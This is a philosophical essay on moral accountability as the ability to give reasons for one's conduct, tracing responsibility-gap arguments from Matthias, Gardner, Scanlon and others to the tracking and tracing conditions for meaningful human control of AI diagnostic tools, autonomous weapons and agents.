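# Moral accountability as the ability to give reasons for one's conduct, and meaningful human control of automated systems

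## What accountability and human control mean in this debate

Moral accountability is a person's ability to explain their conduct to others by giving the reasons they acted on, together with others' expectation that they will do so. Meaningful human control is enough control over an automated system for people to remain morally responsible for what it does. Several philosophers hold that people have meaningful control of a system only if some person can still answer for its behaviour when someone asks why. The debate draws on the older philosophy of moral responsibility, a dispute about learning machines that began in 2004, and diplomatic arguments over autonomous weapons.

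Suppose a doctor uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. Engineers have trained the system on well-established cases, and it now classifies new ones as positive or negative. It classifies this patient's case as positive. The doctor accepts the result and tells the patient, who asks why she thinks he is ill. She can report the output, and perhaps how often such outputs are right, but she does not know what in his case led to the result, and to a large extent neither do the engineers. The example comes from *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, two philosophers at Dutch universities. Even if the diagnosis is correct and the treatment works, the doctor still has not answered the patient's question.

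### Four kinds of responsibility

Much of the confusion about who is responsible for an automated system comes from the different meanings of "responsible", of which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four.

A person is culpable for a wrong when they deserve blame for it because of what they intended, knew or could control. One example is a road crash involving an automated driving system. The parties involved include the driver, the manufacturer, one firm that supplied the digital systems and another that supplied the machine learning, the other drivers whose data went into it, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Somebody could in principle have avoided the crash, but if each party can show that they could not reasonably have predicted or prevented it, as they may be able to, nobody is to blame.

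Moral accountability, the ability to give reasons for one's conduct, is part of ordinary life. Friends ask why you were late or why you turned down a job, usually without looking for someone to blame. A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis lacks moral accountability for it. The legal philosopher John Gardner called the ability to give reasons "basic responsibility" and considered it central to being a reflective person among others. People try to escape culpability, but they have reason to want moral accountability, because without it they could hardly make sense of their own actions or take part in a relationship. People who expect to be asked for their reasons also tend to think harder beforehand about how their actions will affect others.

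Officials have a more formal obligation, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, call public accountability. They must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. In benefits offices, case managers used to meet claimants and had real discretion. When an agency automates the decision, much of that discretion moves to the programmers who translate the statute into software and the analysts who handle the data, and few claimants ever meet either group. In some American states, private contractors built the systems that allocated welfare, and when those systems failed, the contractors could not or would not say why.

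Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain goals and prevent certain harms. People can fall short of it without knowing that they have it. A manager at a technology company may believe that her product benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that its effects on privacy or political freedom are somebody else's job. Others know they have the duty but cannot fulfill it, such as soldiers who have had too little training with a new AI weapon or who cannot resist pressure from their superiors to use it unlawfully.

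Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical literature, objects that grouping these four problems under one label invites confusion, because they have different causes and may need different remedies. For instance, a rule that requires explainable AI might improve public accountability without reducing the problem of blame. This is a good reason to keep the four kinds separate, as the list does, and not to talk about "the" responsibility gap as though one measure could close it.

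### The dilemma of learning machines

The debate began with an argument about blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from the rule that people already apply to machines. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer. The rule is fair because the operator has control. She knows from the operating manual (or, for a candle, from common knowledge) what the device will do, so she can decide what happens.

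A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators adapt to the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a considerable loss. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted this particular failure. It might even be able to prove that average waiting times will fall to a minimum in the long run, though that would not help the executive. The failure is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and an engineer could not remove them all without stopping it from learning.

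His medical case is close to the doctor's, with one difference. A program learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers have made missed cancers highly improbable by accepting more false alarms, which can cause healthy people great expense and distress. The program is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist, and would not be needed if one were available, so the obvious fix of having a pathologist check every result is not an option.

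Matthias argued that a person can justly be held responsible only for what she can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives in light of them. Because neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns in use can know what it will do, he concluded, society must either do without such machines or accept harms for which it can justly hold nobody responsible. He thought the first option unrealistic, because traffic control, planetary exploration and automated diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs and most citizens would not want to go without them. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, and neither its designers, nor the commander who sent it, nor the machine itself can fairly be blamed, then it is wrong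 to use such weapons at all.

Critics have since attacked the argument on several grounds, including that bridges also collapse without anyone being culpable, but its scope matters more here. Matthias opens with two meanings of "responsible": being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, and being a fitting target of resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. His cases are then almost entirely about whom it would be just to blame. The elevator company can explain its own conduct, since it chose a suitable algorithm, implemented it correctly, and can say why it did both.

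### Being blameless and being unable to answer

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore classify the 2004 argument under the culpability gap, which arises when an automated system contributes to a harm and nobody can legitimately be blamed. The moral accountability gap arises when people become less able to understand, explain and reflect on their own and one another's conduct because they act through an automated system.

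They trace the gap to several sources, including opaque software. A long chain of people and programs can leave each member unsure what their own part was and whose reasons governed the whole process. Companies keep the workings of their products secret even when their own engineers understand them. People may also have no incentive to explain themselves to each other, or no setting in which to do it. If that is right, the gap could remain in a hospital that uses a perfectly transparent program but where nobody has time for the patient's question, and it could arise in a bureaucracy that uses very little artificial intelligence.

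Either gap can occur without the other. In the road crash, everyone involved may have a good excuse, and giving an excuse means explaining oneself, for example by saying why one was entitled to believe the road was clear. A culpability gap can therefore exist even when everyone involved answers fully for what they did. Suppose instead that the doctor's hospital requires her to examine each patient before she accepts an output, and she skips the examination. She is at fault and the patient may rightly blame her, but blaming her does not get him the reasons for his diagnosis. Da Silva, discussing answerability (the condition of being open to a demand for one's reasons), makes the general point that the lack of a gap in one form of responsibility does not guarantee the lack of a gap in another. For example, someone may give a full explanation when the injured party needed redress.

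The doctor can still give one honest answer, that she relied on the system because it is right more often than she is. This may be a good reason, and it may really be why she acted. But it explains why she trusted the output, and the patient asked why she thinks he is ill. One of the main disagreements among philosophers in this debate is whether a reason for trusting the system is enough to keep a person accountable.

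### Meaningful human control

The demand for control came from arms policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper in which the British campaign group Article 36 criticised its own government. A minister had just assured parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. However, the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, with no human authorising the attack, would be a small technical step, and would be legal if the controlling system properly applied the laws of war. Article 36 replied that a human always sets the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone is clearly not enough, so it added the word "meaningful" to "human control".

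The group asked for three things in every individual attack. The people in charge must have adequate information, a human must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The information it listed included the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason any specific object has come up as a target. The doctor lacks this last kind of information about her patient.

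Having a human approve each decision is not enough for meaningful control. Article 36 (2016) argued that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains what such a person lacks. She may be able to affect one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may have too little information, or too few options, for her choice to make a difference. Even if her act contributes substantially to the result, she may be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may not understand what the machine can and cannot do. The paper also warns lawmakers against simply naming a responsible human. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge,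 intention and opportunity, so a law that assigns it to someone without them will be unfair and hard to enforce.

A person who relies on a machine can still be in control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. He has perhaps seconds to decide, everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and a computer guides the missile. They hold that he still has meaningful control. Their standard requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in trained hands. A pilot can meet it because he can know what a sensor reading indicates and why it is a reason to fire. The doctor is also in the loop, and nothing happens to the patient without her approval. But she has no grasp of the case for the diagnosis, and so no basis for rejecting this output rather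 than the next one.

Horowitz and Scharre also worried that the phrase, left undefined, would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. Article 36 accepted leaving it undefined, using it to mark a threshold that states still had to negotiate. Philosophers have tried to define it, most influentially Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its behaviour be traceable to at least one suitably placed person (tracing). The term is now also used outside warfare. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes it as a name for whatever kind of control prevents responsibility gaps, in weapons or elsewhere. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) applies it to drivers of partially automated cars, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) to AI agents,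 and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) to emergency teams that work with swarms of machines.

The weapons debate has moved closer to the doctor's case. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for the same campaign group, calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. A human can still make the decision after receiving a recommendation, but the worry is about what that human understands when making it.

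This view assumes that people can give the real reasons for their conduct, which philosophical argument cannot establish. A doctor who works without any machine will readily tell her patient why she thinks he is ill, but she may be wrong about what led her to the diagnosis. If people are often wrong in this way, automation threatens an ability they had only in part. We therefore need evidence about whether people can give their reasons as this view assumes, and about what happens to that ability when they act through an automated system.

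## Accountability as the ability to explain oneself

The philosophers who worry about the doctor's missing answer take their idea of moral accountability partly from John Gardner, a professor of jurisprudence at Oxford who wrote mainly about criminal law. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, which grew out of his 2001 inaugural lecture, Gardner asked why people look for a justification as soon as they notice that they have done something wrong and, if they can't find one, look for an excuse.

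### Why people want to be able to answer

Self-interest explains much of why people offer justifications and excuses. A good one may save them from being punished, paying compensation or having to apologise. Gardner borrowed the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's term "consequential responsibility" for the position of someone who has to bear such consequences. Other things being equal, any sensible person would rather avoid it. Gardner called this explanation the Hobbesian story, and thought it true but shallow.

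His deeper explanation, the Aristotelian story, concerns what it is to be rational. A rational being can follow reasons, and such a being can't help wanting to follow them well. Suppose someone doubts this and asks what reason she has to be rational. She is asking for a reason, so she already accepts the aim she meant to question. A person with that aim also wants her past conduct to make sense. If she has done something wrong, she wants there to have been an adequate reason for it, even if no penalty will follow. "Basic responsibility" is his name for the ability to give this kind of explanation of oneself. (He doubted that the Aristotelian story applies to corporations.)

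Perhaps nobody who asks for reasons can coherently reject all of them, but it does not follow that anyone who asks for reasons must want to explain herself to other people. Gardner (2008) raised this objection against himself in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*. He replied that deciding by reasons and explaining by reasons are one ability, for which the Greeks had one word, *logos*. Translators usually render it as "reason" in Aristotle's *Ethics* and as "speech" in his *Politics*. The reply mostly restates the claim, and it has difficulty accounting for people who act well but cannot say why.

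A legislature can impose consequential responsibility by statute, and people can take it on by contract. Employers and government ministers sometimes bear it for what others did. Nobody can assign basic responsibility, because a person either can explain what she did or cannot. Gardner argued that a law that treats someone as able to explain herself when she isn't creates a legal fiction. He also held that a person has basic responsibility only for her own actions, including her contributions to what others do. A hospital can therefore name the doctor as responsible for its diagnostic system, and she may then have to pay when it fails, but the appointment gives her no reasons to cite. Any basic responsibility she has here is for her own part, such as trusting the system and telling the patient its result.

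Gardner thought that one reason for having penalties is that they put people under pressure to give decent accounts of themselves. He also thought that a country that abolished every criminal sentence and civil remedy should still hesitate before abolishing trials, because a trial gives people a public occasion to explain what they did. But severe penalties can discourage such explanations, since a frightened defendant may do better to deny that she was responsible at all. Someone who values explanation therefore has no general reason to favour harsh punishment.

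### Justifications and excuses

On this account, a person can explain herself in only two ways, by justifying what she did or by excusing it. She justifies an act by claiming that opposing reasons did not defeat every reason for it, and that she acted on some of the undefeated ones. She excuses an act by admitting that it was unjustified but claiming that she had good reasons for the belief or emotion that led to it.

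Gardner imagines a man who strays onto the set of an action film, thinks the attack around him is real and injures somebody in what he takes to be self-defence. Nobody was attacking him, so he had no adequate reason to injure anyone, but he had good reason to be afraid and acted out of fear. His excuse is second best, since he has to concede that reason was against the act. He can still explain what he did in terms of reasons, which is why offering an excuse is a way of asserting basic responsibility, without which a person could have no excuse to offer.

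This can sound perverse, because "making excuses" ordinarily means dodging responsibility. Paulina Sliwa has argued that making excuses is incompatible with taking responsibility. Hieronymi (2021) disagreed in *Taking Responsibility, Defensiveness, and the Blame Game*. If I have hurt you and say "I'm so sorry, I didn't know about your brother", I have given you a fact that may lessen the hurt, and I may still be entirely ready to make amends. She does think that making up excuses is incompatible with taking responsibility. Someone who makes up an excuse tries to make a wrong look smaller than he suspects it is, or doesn't care how large it is as long as it looks small. Gardner can agree, since he doesn't count an invented reason as an explanation.

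Gardner required only that a responsible agent be able to give a "rationally intelligible" account of herself, even if others should not accept it. If someone blocks your driveway and explains that he was late for lunch, his reason is poor, but you can understand it as a reason and argue with him about it.

Some true explanations fail even this test. "The wind blew me sideways" and "depression drove me to self-harm" may both be true, but a person who says such a thing describes herself as an object that something acted on. In Gardner's phrase, she explains herself away. In his example, A hits B, who falls and knocks C over, just as a fridge might have. If instead the blow makes B angry and he knocks C over because he mistakes C for A, B has a reason to give, though a bad one. Even in the first version, B has something to answer for if some action, such as shouting a warning as he fell, would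 have kept C from being knocked over.

On this account, it isn't enough to be able to report what was going through one's mind. Gardner describes a deluded woman who wears a disguise in the street because she believes that the security cameras are following her. She can sincerely say why she wears it, but Gardner denies that she has basic responsibility for wearing it, because no fact supports either the disguise or the belief. The man on the film set was just as wrong about his situation, but he could point to facts that made his mistake reasonable.

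When a doctor tells her patient that "the computer flagged it", she may be giving a reason, namely that she treated the flag as evidence and had grounds for doing so. She may instead be describing how a process carried her along. The result came up, the next screen asked for a treatment plan, and she never considered whether he was ill.

### The women who wanted to plead provocation

Gardner's favourite illustration is a string of controversial English criminal cases from the early 1990s about women who had killed the men who abused them, among them Kiranjit Ahluwalia, Sara Thornton and Emma Humphreys. Two defences could reduce murder to manslaughter. A woman could plead diminished responsibility, using psychiatric evidence that long abuse had left her with "learned helplessness" or a similar disorder. Or she could plead provocation, for which she had to show that it was reasonable to become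 angry enough to kill. Judges had restricted the provocation defence in ways that made it hard for these defendants to use.

For at least some of them, diminished responsibility looked like the easier way to avoid a murder conviction, but the campaign on their behalf insisted on provocation.

Gardner explains this by comparing what a defendant claims about herself under each plea. A woman who pleads provocation claims that she had good reasons to be angry, though not necessarily to kill. She gives an account of herself as a sane adult responding to what a man had done to her. If she pleads diminished responsibility, she attributes the killing to a disorder, and nobody has to ask whether her state of mind was reasonable. She escapes the murder conviction by giving up her claim to be able to answer for what she did.

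The example is limited evidence of what people want because it relies on an interpretation of a campaign, and the campaigners may have wanted the courts to say something about domestic violence in general. Gardner anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that if a provocation verdict does more for the reputation of abused women, we still have to ask why, and the answer depends on the reasonableness of their anger. But he also mentions, with regret, that some campaigners wanted to keep the provocation defence and lower its standard of self-control to allow for learned helplessness. The House of Lords later accepted a version of that proposal. These campaigners wanted the provocation verdict without the demanding claim to reasonableness that made it valuable to Gardner, so not all campaigners can have shared his reason for valuing it.

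The legal scholars Ronnie Mackay and Barry Mitchell objected that Gardner was promoting a stigma against mental illness. In *Reply to Critics*, Gardner (2007) largely kept his position. He agreed that people have treated the mentally ill with great cruelty, and he insisted that his claim held only with other things equal. He accepted that a defendant who faces a very severe sentence may reasonably use whatever plea will work, and held that the law is then at fault for the severity. But he still thought that no self-respecting person would wish to depend on a plea based on mental illness. He argued that it is regrettable when illness leaves someone unable to explain what she did, and that to deny this is to claim that there is nothing wrong with being ill.

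One can accept this without accepting his stronger language about people "demeaning" themselves. A person may reasonably wish she had been able to answer and still feel no shame that she could not.

### Having a reason and giving it later

To have basic responsibility, a person must be able to respond to reasons when she acts and to use those same reasons afterwards to explain what she did. Gardner calls the combination of these two abilities a compound, not a mixture, because he thinks human reasoning and human communication depend on each other.

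The two components can fail at different times. Whether someone has an excuse depends entirely on the moment of the act, so he says a court must disregard what happened afterwards. Whether she can answer also depends on her condition when someone asks. English law treats the same inability to understand as insanity if it was present at the time of the crime, and as unfitness to plead if it is present at the time of the trial. Someone who acted for excellent reasons and then forgot them could no longer account for the act.

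A person explaining her conduct must also give the reasons she actually had. Gardner acknowledged that people often invent better reasons afterwards, but he held that this gives them only the appearance of basic responsibility.

Gardner, unlike Matthias in his argument about learning machines, did not make freedom of choice a condition of responsibility. He thought that people can choose among alternatives but that this freedom is irrelevant to basic responsibility. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint can explain exactly why she did it. The threat gives her a justification, or at least an excuse, and she could have neither if it had taken away her responsibility. Similarly, a person might have very little control over a machine and still fully explain her own dealings with it. Anyone who wants to make moral accountability depend on control over the machine needs an argument beyond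 Gardner's definition.

### Capacity, expectation and duty

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt Gardner's idea under the name of moral accountability, but they describe it in three ways. They introduce the gap as the loss of a capacity. They then define moral accountability as the expectation that a person will answer at least some "why" questions. In their summary of the four kinds of responsibility, they describe it as a duty, under some circumstances, to explain one's reasons and actions to others.

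Gardner closely links the ability to explain oneself with the expectation that one will. Because human beings normally can explain themselves, it is apt to ask someone who has just knocked you over "Why did you do that?" and to expect a justification or excuse in reply. But the ability doesn't by itself create a duty to explain oneself; some norm has to do that. Gardner sees this duty as the most natural consequence of doing wrong, and so as a form of consequential responsibility. People who can explain themselves sometimes have no duty to do so, and sometimes even have a duty to keep quiet.

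The capacity to explain oneself, the expectation that one will, and the duty to do so don't always occur together. If an acquaintance at a party asks why you turned down a job, you know why and she expects to hear, but you don't owe her an explanation. A programmer who turned a benefits statute into software may be able to say why she read a clause as she did, but no claimant knows she exists and nobody will ever ask. The doctor owes her patient an explanation of his diagnosis, and he expects one, but she can't give it.

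"Expectation" can also mean either what people predict or what they are entitled to. Patients may stop predicting that their doctors will explain a diagnosis, once enough of them have heard that the system found something and nobody knows what. They could still be entitled to an explanation. Moral accountability therefore can't be only a matter of what people predict. If it were, the gap would close once everybody gave up asking for explanations, and nobody means that by closing the gap.

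The moral accountability gap is therefore most clearly described as a case in which someone has a duty to explain their conduct but cannot do so. Gardner rejects the popular general principle that "ought" implies "can", which would mean that a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis has no duty to explain it. He accepts only that norms cannot apply to beings that are unable to follow norms at all, such as babies. The doctor can follow norms, so she still has the duty, just as a debtor who has spent the money still owes it. The duty also gives her a reason, before she relies on the system, to examine the patient herself or ask a colleague who could explain the case.

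Gardner's low standard for an answer creates a harder difficulty. If accountability requires only that the doctor give an intelligible reason for what she herself did, she can cite the system's better record, and there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can find a gap in her case only if she must explain both her decision to trust the system and the belief she passed on, that this man is ill. Gardner's theory of basic responsibility does not settle whether she must, because he treats what a person has to explain, and to whom, as questions about duty. The argument for a gap in her case therefore depends on a claim about what doctors owe their patients, which an analysis of the ability to explain oneself cannot replace.

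### Answerability and another meaning of "accountability"

Other philosophers call much the same thing answerability. Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), held that people are responsible for attitudes that depend on their judgment about reasons, such as beliefs, intentions and resentments. Unlike a headache, such an attitude is something others can in principle ask us to defend, and to change if we can't defend it.

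Angela Smith, in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), extended this to things that people don't choose. A woman who forgets a close friend's birthday did not decide to, but her friend can still ask how it happened, because what we remember often reflects what we care about. Smith has made a similar argument about omissions. A lifeguard who carelessly falls asleep while a swimmer struggles did not intend to leave anyone in danger, but his lapse may show how seriously he took the reasons for staying awake.

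Scanlon and Smith ask whether it makes sense to demand reasons from a person, whereas Gardner asks whether the person can give them. The difference is small in most conversations, since people can usually say something about their own attitudes, but it is large for the doctor. She is answerable in Smith's sense for her belief that her patient is ill, because others can ask her to defend a belief, even though her only defence is that she trusts the system. Maximilian Kiener later argued that people can be answerable even for harms that were not their fault.

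In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker objected that Scanlon and Smith had treated different kinds of responsibility as one. In his scheme, conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses her character, meaning what she cares about and is committed to. She is answerable for it when it reflects her judgment about reasons, so that others can ask her what reasons she saw for it. She is accountable for it when others may hold her to account, for instance by resenting or rebuking her because she violated a demand they were entitled to make.

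He separated the first two because people have commitments that do not rest on reasons. A mother may go on loving a violent son after concluding that nothing about him merits it. Her love reveals a great deal about her, but she can give no reasons for it and may not think it needs any. Smith replied in 2012 that a single idea, openness to a demand for justification, underlies all these forms of responsibility, and that blaming someone is itself a way of making that demand. On her view, it still makes sense to ask the mother for her reasons, even if she has none.

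For automated systems, the dispute matters less than the difference in terminology. Shoemaker uses "accountability" for blame and sanction, which puts it close to culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's "moral accountability" is much closer to his "answerability". A reader who misses this difference could easily conclude that punishing someone for a machine's error restores the missing accountability, even though the injured person may be no closer to an explanation.

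### Acting well without being able to say why

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes, as his society taught him, that helping Jim is a kind of theft, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask him who is on the raft, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

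Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argued that Huck deserves moral credit for lying to protect Jim. During the journey he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and he responds to that fact when he lies, even though he never thinks of it as a reason. If she is right, someone can act for a good reason, and be responsible for doing so, without being able to state it. If asked why he lied, Huck would say that he was weak, and so describe a good act as a failing.

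Someone who agrees with Gardner could insist that Huck lacks basic responsibility for the lie, but that is hard to believe of a boy who acts so well. A better reply is that Huck can have the ability to explain himself without having an explanation ready. He knows that Jim trusts him, that Jim calls him his friend, and what will happen to Jim if the men find him. A patient listener could get all of this out of him. He could use it to explain the lie, but a bad theory of morality keeps him from seeing that such things could count in favour of breaking the rules he grew up with.

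Unlike Huck, who has a reason but can't articulate it, the doctor never had the reason her patient is asking for. The features of the case that led to the classification never entered her thinking, so she could not name them however patiently someone questioned her.

This reply makes the ability harder to detect, though, since someone who gives a false account of himself today might give a true one under better questioning. It also doesn't refute Arpaly's main point, that a person can deserve moral credit before he can explain his conduct well. Moral accountability matters for reasons other than credit. Huck cannot defend himself against his own conscience, and until he can say why he protected Jim, Jim can't be sure that he will do it again.

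*Reflection and Responsibility* (Hieronymi, 2014) argues against a different assumption, that people are responsible because they can reflect. On this common view, we differ from simpler creatures because we are aware of our own thoughts and can step back from them and make sure they are as we want them to be. Hieronymi calls this line of thought "subtly, but badly, confused". It models our control over our thoughts on the way we handle ordinary objects. We can look at a chair, decide where we want it and move it there. But we form the belief that it is raining by settling whether it is raining, not by deciding to have that belief and putting it in place. Once we have settled the question, we can be asked for our grounds, whether or not we were watching ourselves think.

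This leaves most of Gardner's account intact, because he never said that responsibility comes from supervising one's own mind. He complained that philosophers since Kant had paid too much attention to how reason relates to the will and too little to how it relates to communication. The objection is more serious for anyone who describes moral accountability as a habit of reflecting on one's actions, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci sometimes do. An experienced nurse may see at a glance that a patient is deteriorating and call for help without reflecting. She can still be accountable for it if she can say afterwards what she saw, and she needs to reflect only when she gives that answer.

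Hieronymi and Gardner disagree about where responsibility begins. Hieronymi uses the term "answerable agency" for activity open to questions that one's own reasons would answer. She thinks that some animals and very young children have it, although they aren't morally responsible, and suspects that moral responsibility is a further layer. Gardner holds that children acquire a sense of themselves when they start to ask "why?" and learn to expect the same question in return. He thinks a responsible being must be able to take part in that exchange as well as act for reasons. Gardner's seems the better account of moral accountability in particular, since a cat can have a reason to scratch at the door but cannot tell anyone what it is.

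### Whether one must always answer to someone

We usually speak of being accountable *to* someone, which is odd if accountability is an ability. Stephen Darwall made this relation central in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), where he held that to be morally accountable is to be subject to demands that other people have the authority to make. The criminal law theorist Antony Duff, whose views are partly similar, held that a claim that someone is responsible for something is incomplete until we can say to whom they are responsible.

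Gardner accepted that explaining oneself requires a listener, but he saw no reason why basic responsibility should require a particular one. He could give the same account of a wrong to a judge at the Old Bailey, to friends in the pub and to strangers on the bus. People do adapt their explanations to their audience, for instance when a defendant decides whether to present an attack as a reason for self-defence or for anger. They do this to get a better result, but they must already have an account to adapt. The account succeeds if it gives good reasons for what they did, even if nobody finds it persuasive.

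Duff answered with an example in which I have been unkind to my aunt. If a stranger on the bus demands an explanation, I can tell him that it is none of his business, and a judge would say that I don't have to explain it to the court. In his *Reply to Critics*, Gardner agreed that neither the stranger nor the judge has a right to an explanation. He described basic responsibility as "a capacity and a propensity" to answer for oneself. People who have it always have some reason to explain themselves, but that doesn't give them a duty to do so, and only a duty can be owed to a person.

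Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, concluded that he and Duff did not really disagree about the concept. He argued that a person can owe someone the use of an ability, but not the ability itself. Someone is responsible in Duff's sense if she is able to explain herself and somebody else has a right to her explanation. Gardner called his own sense basic because a person must have the ability before she can be responsible in Duff's sense, but he did not claim that his sense was logically prior.

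Duff and Gardner disagreed about why a wrong can be "none of your business". Duff thought that when he learns of a stranger's bad behaviour towards her parents, he has no reason at all to call her to account. Gardner thought that everyone has some reason to care about every wrong, but that the correct response is most often to "butt out", because nobody has the energy to attend to them all and some interference backfires. They also disagreed about where a right to an explanation comes from. Duff based it on an existing relationship, so a citizen answers to the courts of her own country as a citizen, and a visitor answers to them as a guest. Gardner replied that a driver may have to answer to a court for running a red light simply because traffic laws prevent accidents, whether she is a citizen, a tourist or a smuggled migrant.

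Gardner also criticized the general demand for accountability, calling the "cult" of accountability "a plague of our age". Being able to explain oneself does not give everyone else the right to demand an explanation, and people often use this supposed right to bully others or trick them into incriminating themselves.

Darwall is right about an important part of the doctor's case. She owes the explanation to her patient because he is her patient and it is his body. A journalist who asks about him has no such claim, and the doctor would be wrong to answer. But her relation to the patient does not explain why she fails to explain the diagnosis. She could not explain it any better to a colleague, a judge or herself. If the hospital also makes her answer to a review board, she will only be able to tell the board what she told him.

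## How the ability to give reasons enters the conditions for human control

For the doctor to be able to answer her patient, the way she and the system work together has to change before he asks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify that change with their two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Both conditions come from a theory of individual responsibility that is not about machines.

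### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two American philosophers, published that theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They wanted to show that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully determine those actions. In one example, a learner steers a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car to the right if she had tried anything else. She could not have made the car go another way, but she did steer it. Fischer and Ravizza say she had guidance control, which depends on the process that actually led to the action. They call this process the mechanism.

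The mechanism must respond to reasons. In a broad range of hypothetical cases where the same mechanism operates and there are strong reasons to act differently, the person must recognise those reasons, and in at least some of these cases the mechanism must lead the person to act on them. The standard is moderate because people who see what they should do and fail to do it are often still responsible. A man with severe agoraphobia does not meet this standard if he sees a stranger in trouble outside and knows he could help without serious risk, but still can't leave the house.

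The mechanism must also be the person's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that her decisions affect the world, accepting that others may react to her because of those effects, and basing both views on evidence. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but through a mechanism that is not his. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns that method and can't use it to avoid blame for the decision.

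Neither the condition of responding to reasons nor the ownership condition requires a person to be able to state her reasons. Huckleberry Finn, for example, responds to good reasons that he cannot state. The ownership condition comes closer to moral accountability, since a person who knows that others may resent what she does also knows that they may ask her to explain it. But she may still be unable to answer them. The ability to give reasons becomes a condition of control only later, when philosophers extend the theory to machines.

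### From one mind to a system of people and machines

The extension starts from the idea that a mechanism need not be inside one person's head. Some philosophers hold that a person's mind can include the tools she uses, such as a notebook that a forgetful man relies on in place of his memory. If so, the doctor, software, screen and hospital procedures may together form the mechanism that leads to a diagnosis, and the questions Fischer and Ravizza asked about a person can be asked about the whole arrangement.

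Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it would mean for such an arrangement to respond to reasons. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and you go to make coffee when Federer is about to win. While you are away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see him serve for the match, and switch off, believing he is champion. The real match later resumes and he wins. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick therefore required that a belief track the truth, which means that you would not hold it if it were false, and would still hold it if it were true in slightly different circumstances.

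A system under meaningful human control must track both the relevant facts and people's moral reasons. A weapon's sensors, for example, would report children at the target if there were any and would not if there were none, and the attack would not go ahead if the people responsible had reason to call it off. The paper illustrates the difference between tracking and mere success with a program that sorted photographs of wolves from those of huskies. The program did well, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it had learned to detect snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

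A system can track people's reasons without a person being nearby when it acts or approving each step. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still track people's reasons on a road with no cyclists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the tracking condition applies to people and machines together, so a human can supply the responsiveness that the machine lacks.

The ownership condition became the tracing condition. Philosophers already used "tracing" for cases such as the driver who is too drunk to control his car when he crashes. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. The new condition extends this idea from one person at two times to many people and the machines between them. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and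 what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately react to them because of what the system does.

Meaningful human control requires that the same person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. A weapon's programmers may know its limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though the programmers and commanders have all the necessary understanding between them. Bringing that understanding together in one person can be demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular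 place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* loosens the condition by allowing a responsible "human or institution" to have the understanding. This is too weak for moral accountability, because a hospital may have everything there is to know about its diagnostic system in its files while no one who works there can explain a result.

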